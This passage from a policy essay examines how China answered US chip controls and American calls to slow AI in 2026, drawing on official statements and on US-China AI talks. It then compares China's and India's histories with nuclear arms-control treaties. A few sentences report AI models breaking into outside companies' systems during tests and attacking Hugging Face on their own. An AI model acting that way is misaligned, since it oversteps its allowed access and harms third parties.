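China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the controls. In June 2014, the same month Xi reminded scientists of China's defeat in the war that began in 1894, the government adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Industrial interest alone would very likely have produced such a plan, since chips are profitable and have military uses, and the United States, the European Union and Japan have all since put public money into chip factories. The history may have helped Xi win support for the expense.

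The controls raised demand for Huawei's chips, which Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy while they could still get better ones from Nvidia. In April 2025, as Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, Huawei was preparing to ship its Ascend 910C in large numbers, according to a Reuters report in DW's *川普禁NVIDIA晶片出口中國 「副作用」讓華為受惠？*. The 910C combines two older processors in one package. Reuters' sources compared its performance to the H100's but did not consider it a technical breakthrough.

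Quantity is the bigger problem. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in showing that the controls work. Still, a gap of that size makes it hard to explain why Beijing has repeatedly discouraged companies from buying American chips that Washington was willing to sell.

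| Nvidia chip | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Blocked sales in October 2022 | Objected |
| A800, H800 | Blocked sales in October 2023 | Objected |
| H20 | Stopped sales in April 2025, reopened them in July | Told companies to halt new orders |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Left it open to sale in 2025 | Effectively blacklisted it |
| H200 | Began case-by-case licensing in January 2026 | Still had no clear position in May 2026 |

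Chinese chipmakers gain when Nvidia leaves, but the companies that train AI models lose. Shares in one chip start-up, MetaX, rose 755 percent on their first day of trading in December 2025 (DW's *中国芯片初创公司沐曦上市首日暴涨755%* (2025)). TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected* reports that companies training AI models hesitated to give up Nvidia's hardware for weaker alternatives, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of getting American chips would be "huge, really huge". Tencent said in August 2025 that it had enough chips and no plans to buy the H20, but regulators had just discouraged such purchases, so it had reason to say this whether or not it was true.

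China's refusal also makes sense as bargaining. In early 2023, more than two years before Lutnick's interview, Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University, argued that technology was America's "nuclear weapon" and that China should strike back with its own, "its market" (translated in Sinification's *US-China Chip War*). The Congressional Research Service suggested in September 2025 that Beijing might be using its security complaints about the H20 to press for better chips. Trump offered the H200 three months later, which is consistent with successful bargaining, although Nvidia had also been lobbying for more sales.

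The long delay in H200 sales to China fits a plan to protect Huawei and its suppliers much better than it fits offense at Lutnick's words. If those words caused Beijing to refuse the H20, it should have welcomed the H200, a much better chip that came without an insult. A Chinese trade publication did recommend buying H200s to relieve shortages while China continued to replace imports, according to ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026). Chinese AI laboratories also wanted the chips, but in May 2026 sales were still caught in disputes inside both governments, as Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *What is going on with H200 chip sales to China?*

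Beijing was willing to slow its own AI companies somewhat in order to depend less on the United States, so it seems to have feared foreign control more than delay. A government that feared delay above everything else would take every chip it could get. In effect, Beijing limited its own compute, though not for safety, and the limit probably felt looser while companies could rent chips abroad.

### Does a compute lead help safety talks?

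In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that chip controls would make agreement with China on AI safety more likely. It estimated that tighter enforcement could extend the American lead from several months to between 12 and 24 months. If the two countries were level, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would ease that pressure on the American side and give Washington leverage over Beijing. Anthropic therefore considered the prospects for talks "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

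A company with a two-year lead could plausibly delay for three months and stay ahead, but Anthropic does not explain why a government two years behind would agree to a limit that kept it there. Washington could offer chips in exchange for inspections, for example, though each chip it sold would shorten the US lead, and Anthropic wants the controls tightened.

Washington has traded controls away before. In July 2025 it dropped licence requirements on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service. This shows that chip controls can win concessions from China, but the concession was on magnets rather than AI, and China had its own leverage because it could restrict the magnet supply.

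Anthropic offers no past case in which a large lead produced a safety agreement, and the Cold War record is mixed. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and accepted the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when the two sides were nearly equal. But it signed the partial ban on nuclear testing in 1963, when it had perhaps a seventh as many warheads as the United States. That treaty let both sides keep testing underground, so it did not lock in the American lead.

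The obvious reply to Anthropic is that chip controls make every safety proposal look like containment. If the same Americans ask China to slow down and ask Washington to hold China back, Beijing has little reason to believe that the first request is about safety. Chinese officials don't need to remember the Opium Wars to be suspicious. In an August letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) restated his idea in more careful language and added a ceiling. It proposed that Washington hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's and sell it chips only slightly better than its own, so as to "extend Chinese dependence on the U.S. hardware stack".

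On 12 June 2026 the US government gave Chinese sceptics an example of a safety measure that also denied foreigners technology. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered this workaround narrow and no worse than what users could already do with other models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

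Three days later, Yao Xu and Guo Borui published an analysis, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They focus on Anthropic, especially an essay Amodei published the day before the order, in which he called for mandatory testing of powerful models and, again, for tighter chip controls. Yao and Guo think the testing rules would suit Anthropic, which already pays for such tests, and would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They see the talk of a coalition of democracies as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration, and the June order as proof that this did not protect the company.

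Yao and Guo's argument does not depend on Chinese history, and a sceptical American could have written most of it. Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use, and they answer that a framework truly meant for human safety would apply the ban everywhere. By that reasoning, a safety rule that also restrained the United States abroad would be harder to dismiss as strategy. The two scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, but if many officials think as they do, better terms could win some of those officials over.

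There is also evidence against the containment reply. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), while the chip controls were in place and the American lead was far shorter than the one Anthropic recommends. If the controls made Beijing reject every safety proposal, it should have refused to discuss the subject at all. But talking is a much smaller concession than accepting a limit, so the controls could still lead Beijing to reject a limit when somebody proposes one.

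The November rule was a harder test, because it came three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Xi broke with nearly fifty years of precedent to welcome Trump at the airport, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted there, thought Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to stop further controls. The meeting left the chip dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). But Xi asked for closer coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Beijing could still take the countermeasures it had threatened, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony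 to the United States was due to expire later that month, but neither ministry had threatened to close the AI channel.

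## How has China answered calls to slow AI and offers of safety agreements?

Beijing and Washington were in contact about AI before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. On 7 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the two countries would hold AI talks within weeks. According to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), the spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that they were keeping in touch on the subject. Beijing probably already expected to hold talks with the American government when it dismissed the American slowdown calls a week later.

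### The September refusal

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for a slowdown, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as they could without losing the American lead over China.

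Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, gave the first reply on 14 September, with the remark about "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He did not mention chips or the American lead. Reporters asked again the next day, and Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) has his fuller answer. He said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Despite his complaint about fear-mongering, he did not deny the danger, and said that China took both the inherent and the secondary risks of AI seriously. In Chinese safety documents, inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, and secondary risks are effects on society such as lost jobs.

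China's minister of state security had published an essay that same weekend listing six main risks from AI, one of them to the security of the political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A minister with that worry will want tighter control over what models produce and who can use them, and a training pause in California would do little to provide it.

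On 14 September Chinese authorities also released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which updates an official classification of AI risks and recommends technical and regulatory measures against them. The first two versions came out in September 2024 and September 2025, so the third was due and is very unlikely to be a response to an essay published two days earlier. The frameworks are non-binding guidance, but they show that Chinese regulators like to sort risks into types and attach a safeguard to each. The regulators have not tried to control the speed of the whole field.

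Experts interviewed by the state newspaper Global Times made the harsher accusations. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies struggling to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that none of them would slow down themselves. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not produced an overwhelming lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports both comments and cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. The figure supports Ma's claim that American companies are nervous, but it weakens the complaint that a slowdown would lock in their lead, although the big American advantage is in compute.

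Chinese-language readers could also read the opposite view. HKCNA's *記者問AI要不要“踩刹車”，特朗普先想到中國* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong news agency, criticised Trump for immediately bringing up the race with China when a reporter asked about slowing AI. It also quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Coxon wanted the US and China to control the pace of AI together, and warned that if they failed to do so, a race between them could be just as dangerous as one between companies.

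### An incident channel twelve days later

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. On 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and extended their trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the next exchange on AI would take place "by November".

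The arrangement has little substance. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The two sides also use different names for the dialogue. According to CBS News, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. An earlier attempt at such talks, in Geneva in May 2024, led to very little.

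Beijing rejected a slowdown on 14 September and had accepted an incident channel by 26 September, but it may not have changed its mind. Company executives had suggested the slowdown, whereas the American government had proposed the channel, and US officials had announced it before the two presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). No government had offered China a slowdown, and Trump had rejected the idea himself. Guo's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond if an American president proposed an equal limit.

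The channel also requires China to give up almost nothing. Neither side has to train a smaller model or build fewer data centres, and both have the same duty to give warning. China may even benefit more than the United States. Most of the alarming incidents that became public in 2026 involved American models, including several that broke into outside companies' systems during tests, and Beijing would presumably like Washington to tell it about the next one before it becomes public.

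China's response also concerns its standing. On 28 September Guo said that China would continue the AI dialogue, and Xinhua's Japanese service, in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), quotes him tying it to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and equality". A jointly run forum treats the two governments as equals, unlike a slowdown designed to preserve one side's lead. The Century of Humiliation may make Chinese leaders value equal treatment more, but leaders of any rising power would probably like it too.

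Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, sounded almost enthusiastic about cooperation in an interview that Newsweek published on 30 September. He wanted the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and not to run an arms race, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He also argued that openness made AI safer, citing a Chinese open-weight model (which anybody can download and run) that helped to stop OpenAI models when they attacked the start-up Hugging Face on their own in July. China leads in open-weight models, so this argument also serves its interests. Still, his call for brakes shows that he does not oppose every form of restraint.

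### The November talks

In early October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster set out what Beijing hoped to get from the November AI talks with the United States. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* quotes a Chinese participant in the negotiations, who said the September round had been too rushed for details. The article called for the two countries to agree on what a major risk is and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. It also called for more countries to have a say, and for rules on which incidents a government must report, how fast, and what the penalties are for failing to. Such penalties would make reporting a real obligation, and nothing Washington had published went so far.

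Describing the American agenda on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had still not announced a date, who would staff the channel, or which incidents would qualify. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

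The two governments do not seem to have held a separate round in November, or at least did not publicise one. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Xinhua reports that Xi appealed in general terms for coordination and human control, but it reports no agreement on AI. Trump told NBC that both men wanted "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

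Bessent went further on 20 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua's account does not include this. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that promise to conventional war. If Beijing confirmed it, it would be the most substantial result of the autumn. Even then, it would limit how armies use AI but not how fast companies build more capable models. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

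### The Hong Kong forum

Amodei and Sam Altman published new essays on 30 November, this time saying they had slowed their own companies. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said OpenAI had slowed "at a real competitive cost". Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities, and a US safety body that could block unsafe jumps in capability.

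The delays were a small test of Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would really slow down. Two companies said they had, though six weeks is a short time, and better security protects Anthropic's secrets from competitors as well as protecting the public. If suspicion of American motives had been the only Chinese objection, the delays should have reduced that suspicion a little.

Two days later, senior Chinese experts rejected the calls again at a forum in Hong Kong, according to Faisal, who cites the South China Morning Post. A local university held the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that nobody should restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". He would restrict only systems that can exceed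 their original design or change their own objectives. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, likewise reports that the experts wanted safety measures and global cooperation, but alongside continued innovation.

Gao objects for a different reason than Ma: he doubts that the danger is great enough to justify general limits. An American company can't answer that objection by slowing down first. But Gao is a computer scientist and Ma follows the telecoms business, so the difference may reflect their backgrounds more than any change in Chinese thinking.

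Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, did not want a few company chiefs to set the pace of AI. He preferred to leave it to evidence and the market, and proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of room for new designs. The comparison supports Amodei more than Gong may have intended, because a waiting period before deployment and a public body that can block it would be fairly ordinary rules in aviation. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers and can ground every aircraft of a type after a crash. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019.

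Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), does not mention the dispute. It quotes Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, as saying that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. If Beijing had planned the forum as a public rebuke to Silicon Valley, its main news agency would presumably have covered the rebuke.

### The reasons Chinese speakers gave

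Nine Chinese officials and experts objected to American proposals or conduct on AI between September and December. Xie Feng and Mao Ning were talking about American policy in general, not the slowdown. Some of the others gave several reasons, so the table lists the one each emphasised.

| Speaker | Position | Date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry | 14 September | Present rivalry |
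| Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry | 15 September | Unequal treatment: no country or company can decide alone |
| Xin Qiang | Fudan University | 14 September | Unequal treatment: rules should not lock in a lead |
| Ma Jihua | Industry analyst | 14 and 16 September | Present rivalry |
| Li Yong | Trade researcher | 16 September | Present rivalry |
| Zhou Mi | Trade researcher | 16 September | Present rivalry |
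| Xie Feng | Ambassador to the US | 30 September | Present rivalry |
| Mao Ning | Foreign ministry | 16 November | Unequal treatment: no closed circles |
| Gao Wen | Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2 December | Doubt that the risk justifies limits |
| Gong Ke | AI strategy institute | 2 December | Doubt that company chiefs should set the pace |

None of them mentioned the Century of Humiliation or the missed industrial revolutions, at least in the remarks that journalists quoted. Ma came closest, with the official phrase about a "new round of technological revolution". Xie Feng's "iron curtain" is also a historical image, but it comes from the Cold War. Even the charge that Americans wanted to preserve their supremacy came mostly from scholars and analysts. Faisal attributes it to the foreign ministry, but Guo did not make it in the replies that Xinhua published.

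In 2026 senior figures invoked historical grievances on major occasions, as when Xi warned in July of "new historical injustice". The spokespeople who answered specific American proposals did not mention them. They were mostly addressing foreign reporters, who might not have been persuaded by references to the Opium Wars, and officials may well talk differently at home. Still, their silence is some evidence that Beijing doesn't use this history mainly as an excuse for refusing limits, because the autumn of 2026 was an obvious time to do so. It is weaker evidence about what officials believe, since a lesson they learned at school can influence them even if they never mention it.

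China repeated its complaint about unequal treatment just before the Shenzhen summit. The United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, and a reporter asked Mao Ning whether it would affect the summit. According to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), she said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. She did not threaten the summit, and Beijing could object to being left out of the group while still meeting the United States, its leading member, three days later.

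### What China proposes instead

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023. It states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and it opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. It also calls on governments to test AI systems according to risk and keep them under human control, but it sets no limit on compute or model capabilities.

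Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for international cooperation on AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. *Hong Kong can serve as a ‘launch pad’ for AI firms* (Li, 2026) reports that Xi called in July 2026 for AI to drive shared prosperity in all countries, and that Hong Kong's finance chief then took up the theme. The same month, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva told the first session of a UN dialogue on AI governance that China was helping other countries share the benefits of AI.

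These proposals address the complaint about unequal treatment, because every state gets a say and poorer ones get training and technology. They also suit China, which can expect more sympathy from many developing countries than from a small group of rich democracies. So far, though, they do very little to restrain AI. A body of 193 members would struggle to agree on a limit for frontier models in the few months between model generations.

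Washington rejects the UN route. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the new dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance", and he called the alternative "a globalist scheme of control". Beijing therefore risks little by recommending the UN, since it can be fairly sure that the Americans will refuse. Yet China accepted the incident channel, which is separate from the UN, so it seems to prefer including every country but not to require it.

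### Chinese scientists who asked for limits

Some well-known Chinese scientists have supported firmer limits than their government proposes. In March 2023 Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed an open letter that asked all laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later he and Zhang Yaqin signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, however, Zhang called technical risks "manageable challenges". He may have changed his mind, or he may consider the risks both severe and manageable.

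The most detailed of these statements came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its signers included Zeng, Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The head of Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, also signed, as did Western scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signers proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help, deceiving its makers, and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

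The signatories spoke as individuals, although Xue has also chaired an expert committee that advises the government on AI. A red line limits every country equally, and the leader would have to stop there first. A latecomer would be free to catch up until somebody got near the line. None of the nine Chinese objections, except perhaps Gao's, would apply to such a rule with much force.

And Gao's own exception comes close to it. Much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Gao would restrict systems that can change their own objectives, which some self-improving systems could presumably do. So he and Amodei disagree largely about timing. Amodei wants companies to slow down as they approach dangerous capabilities, whereas Gao would leave them alone until a system has such capabilities. Xue, who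 moderated the panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when one of their models was about to exceed the boundaries they had set, which is a problem for Gao's approach.

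## Why did China and India both reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and why did only China join?

In June 1968 the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a "thoroughly unequal treaty" (translated in Peking Review, 1968). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls the same treaty "the cornerstone" of the world's efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. China's position changed, since the treaty still has the same two classes of member. India rejected the treaty in 1968 in similar terms and has never joined.

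Comparing China and India helps test how far a grievance narrative can drive a decision. Both were large, poor countries that had recently escaped foreign domination and talked about it a great deal. But China first tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974, so the treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 put China among the five nuclear-weapon states and India among the rest. China refused to join for more than twenty years, even though the treaty had offered it this higher rank since 1968, so rank alone can't explain its decision. Grievance alone can't explain it either, because China eventually joined while India stayed out.

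### "A big fraud"

China began objecting to nuclear treaties five years before the NPT. On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. The three had already tested hundreds of bombs, most of them above ground. China carried out its first test fifteen months after the agreement, on a steel tower in the Xinjiang desert. Starting underground would have been slower and more expensive.

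In August, Peking Radio said that the three powers were trying "to bind China hand and foot". NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reports that the State Department denied this. The denial was misleading, because the Chinese were right about what Washington wanted. A month earlier, President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Khrushchev wasn't interested.

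Beijing answered the test ban with its own proposal, set out in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Every country would destroy its nuclear weapons. As first steps, they would close all military bases abroad, set up a nuclear-free zone covering the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and stop all tests, including underground ones. The wording set equal limits, but the United States would have lost a worldwide network of bases while China lost nothing by closing foreign bases. The plan would also have ended China's bomb programme, but Beijing could be sure that the other powers would refuse, much as it can be sure they will refuse its United Nations proposals on AI. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) describes China's long habit of championing arms control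 that is popular with most countries but unacceptable to the United States.

When China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964, it repeated that the 1963 treaty was "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) gives the aim as breaking the nuclear monopoly, and complains about the powers that held it: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Most of the statement is about present dangers, such as American submarines with nuclear missiles in the Taiwan Strait, even if that line sounds like wounded pride. The statement does not mention the Opium Wars. American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War and had threatened it openly in 1955. Mao decided to build a bomb in January of that year, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan.

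The People's Daily drew much more on historical grievance in 1968. "Unequal treaties" is the usual Chinese name for the agreements that foreign powers forced on the Qing, and the newspaper's commentator accused the superpowers of wanting to turn other countries into "protectorates". He quoted a saying that magistrates may burn down houses while common people may not even light a lamp. But China was already one of the magistrates in this comparison, because it had carried out seven nuclear tests and the NPT would have let it keep every bomb. The commentator didn't mention this when he spoke up for the countries without nuclear weapons.

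Beijing had other reasons to stay out of the treaty in 1968. The same commentary describes the NPT as part of an encirclement of China, in which the superpowers would offer nuclear protection to India. There was also a dispute about who could sign for China. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), an American list of the treaty's members, shows that the government on Taiwan signed in China's name on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature. Beijing did not take China's seat at the United Nations until 1971, and joining a treaty that treated its rival as China would have been humiliating.

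### Why China joined in 1992

The NPT would have recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state in 1968 just as it did in 1992, so recognition cannot explain why Beijing changed its mind when it did. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a dissertation that draws on interviews with Chinese officials, dates the internal debate to 1987 or 1988. Some officials had noticed that China opposed the treaty on principle but had already made promises that matched most of its duties, so membership would be "cost-free".

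China would have had to give up more by joining the NPT a few years earlier. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others get the bomb, and Medeiros writes that in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a basic weapon design and highly enriched uranium. China wanted to balance India, and its scientists also learned from Pakistan's enrichment technology. By the later 1980s China was giving less help, and Pakistan depended on that help less. That may be one reason China seemed to give up nothing by joining.

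Of the several explanations for China's decision to join, the official one is that its beliefs changed. *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, a piece from the state broadcaster CGTN, says Beijing realised in the 1980s that the treaty was good for peace and development. Some independent evidence supports this. Medeiros found Chinese writers who worried about a Japanese or Taiwanese bomb, and Zou Yunhua, a colonel and arms control expert, wrote in 1990 that the treaty had defects but had helped to restrain countries close to building weapons. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, was more sceptical, arguing in *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996) that China had mostly adjusted its tactics to new circumstances and had changed its basic ideas about security little.

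Concern for China's image fits the timing better. Developing countries had been joining the NPT in large numbers, so Beijing was objecting on their behalf to a treaty they had accepted. Then the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and Western governments isolated China. When France announced in June 1991 that it would join, China was set to be the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. Beijing announced its own decision that August, during a visit by the Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first leader of a large rich democracy to visit since the killings. Nanthasakulkarn, in *China and Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, also concludes that China joined to restore its image. But Japan provided about 70 percent of China's development aid and had suspended much of it, so China also had a strong financial reason to improve its image.

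Medeiros is best known for arguing that American diplomacy played a large and lasting part in changing Chinese policy, a case he later developed in *Reluctant Restraint*. But his own evidence gives the United States a fairly modest role in China's decision to join the NPT. Washington had made membership a condition for nuclear trade, and China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors. The clearest effects of American pressure came after that decision and concerned exports. In 1992, for example, China dropped the sale of a small reactor to Iran just before Congress voted on China's trade status. American pressure therefore explains how strictly China kept its promises better than why it made them.

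These fairly weak motives were probably sufficient because the treaty recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state. China could please Japan, match France and end its dispute with friendly developing countries without giving up any warheads. A country that first tested a nuclear device after the treaty's cut-off date would have had to disarm to get the same benefits. The NPT did not cap China's arsenal, and China has stayed out of the American and Russian agreements that set such caps. In the statement it attached on joining, Beijing no longer called the treaty unequal. Now a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, it instead asked the countries "with the largest nuclear arsenals" to disarm first.

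### Sha Zukang and the vote of 1995

Sha Zukang led China's delegation for most of the 1995 conference on whether to extend the NPT. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), he called China "history sensitive". He said Western countries had invaded and bullied China, then kept it under sanctions, and had written the NPT before Beijing was in the United Nations. "Why should we join?" he recalled the Chinese asking. This is very direct testimony that history influenced Chinese policy, but the history was mostly that of the Cold War, within the officials' own lifetimes.

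Sha had worked for years to make the treaty permanent. When he reached New York, he learned that Beijing had decided to support only another 25 years, because a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear states keep their weapons forever. He says he got the decision reversed. Many sponsors of the permanent extension were poor countries friendly to China, so opposing the extension would mean opposing them. A fixed term would also give governments that wanted nuclear weapons a date to prepare for. Since a majority of members already supported a permanent treaty, China could no longer stop it.

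In the first of these arguments, solidarity with poorer countries, once the public reason for rejecting the NPT, became a reason to make the treaty permanent. Those countries may not have chosen freely. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the 1995 conference, argues that American dominance after the Cold War let Washington entrench a system that many governments considered unjust. Sha recalled that the American envoy had visited more than a hundred countries. His second argument reflects China's position as a country with something to protect. He said the spread of nuclear weapons was not in anyone's interest, "certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's". Sha presents himself as the hero of these events and gives the wrong year for China's accession to the treaty, so the details of his account may be unreliable.

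### A limit that cost China something

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is harder to reconcile with the view that China accepts only limits that suit it. By then the United States had conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests and China 45, so a universal ban left American designers with far more data. They also had better computers to analyze it.

Chinese and American positions looked almost impossible to reconcile when the test ban talks began in 1994, according to Medeiros (2001). China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, which would have left a large loophole, but dropped this demand in June 1996. In July the Chinese Government asked for a test ban that was "fair, reasonable and verifiable", and held what it said was its last test. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that China signed the treaty immediately after the United States when it opened for signature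 in September.

Johnston considers the test ban good evidence that concern for status can influence Chinese policy. In *Social States* (2008), he argues that the treaty left China's weapons designers at a disadvantage and that no reward or threat from others was large enough to make up for it. In his account, China wanted to avoid standing alone against a treaty that nearly everyone else supported. If he is right, the wish for respect that feeds grievance can also help a country accept restraint, provided that it would lose the respect of countries it cares about by refusing.

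China's signature counts for a little less because it came after China had finished a series of tests, aimed largely at smaller and more modern warheads, and because China has never ratified the treaty, as Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records. The United States hasn't ratified it either. Even so, China made a political commitment that left it behind its main rival, which is more than the incident channel it accepted in 2026 required.

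### India's demand for balanced obligations

India at first strongly supported nuclear limits. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, and in August 1963 India signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within days of its conclusion. India, a former British colony, welcomed a treaty that China was calling a fraud. The treaty barely constrained India, which had a civilian nuclear programme but no plans for a test.

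India's position became much less comfortable after China defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, allowed scientists to study how to carry out an underground nuclear explosion, and India began looking for a nuclear power that would promise to defend it. It never got a guarantee it could trust, although the People's Daily accused the superpowers of giving it one.

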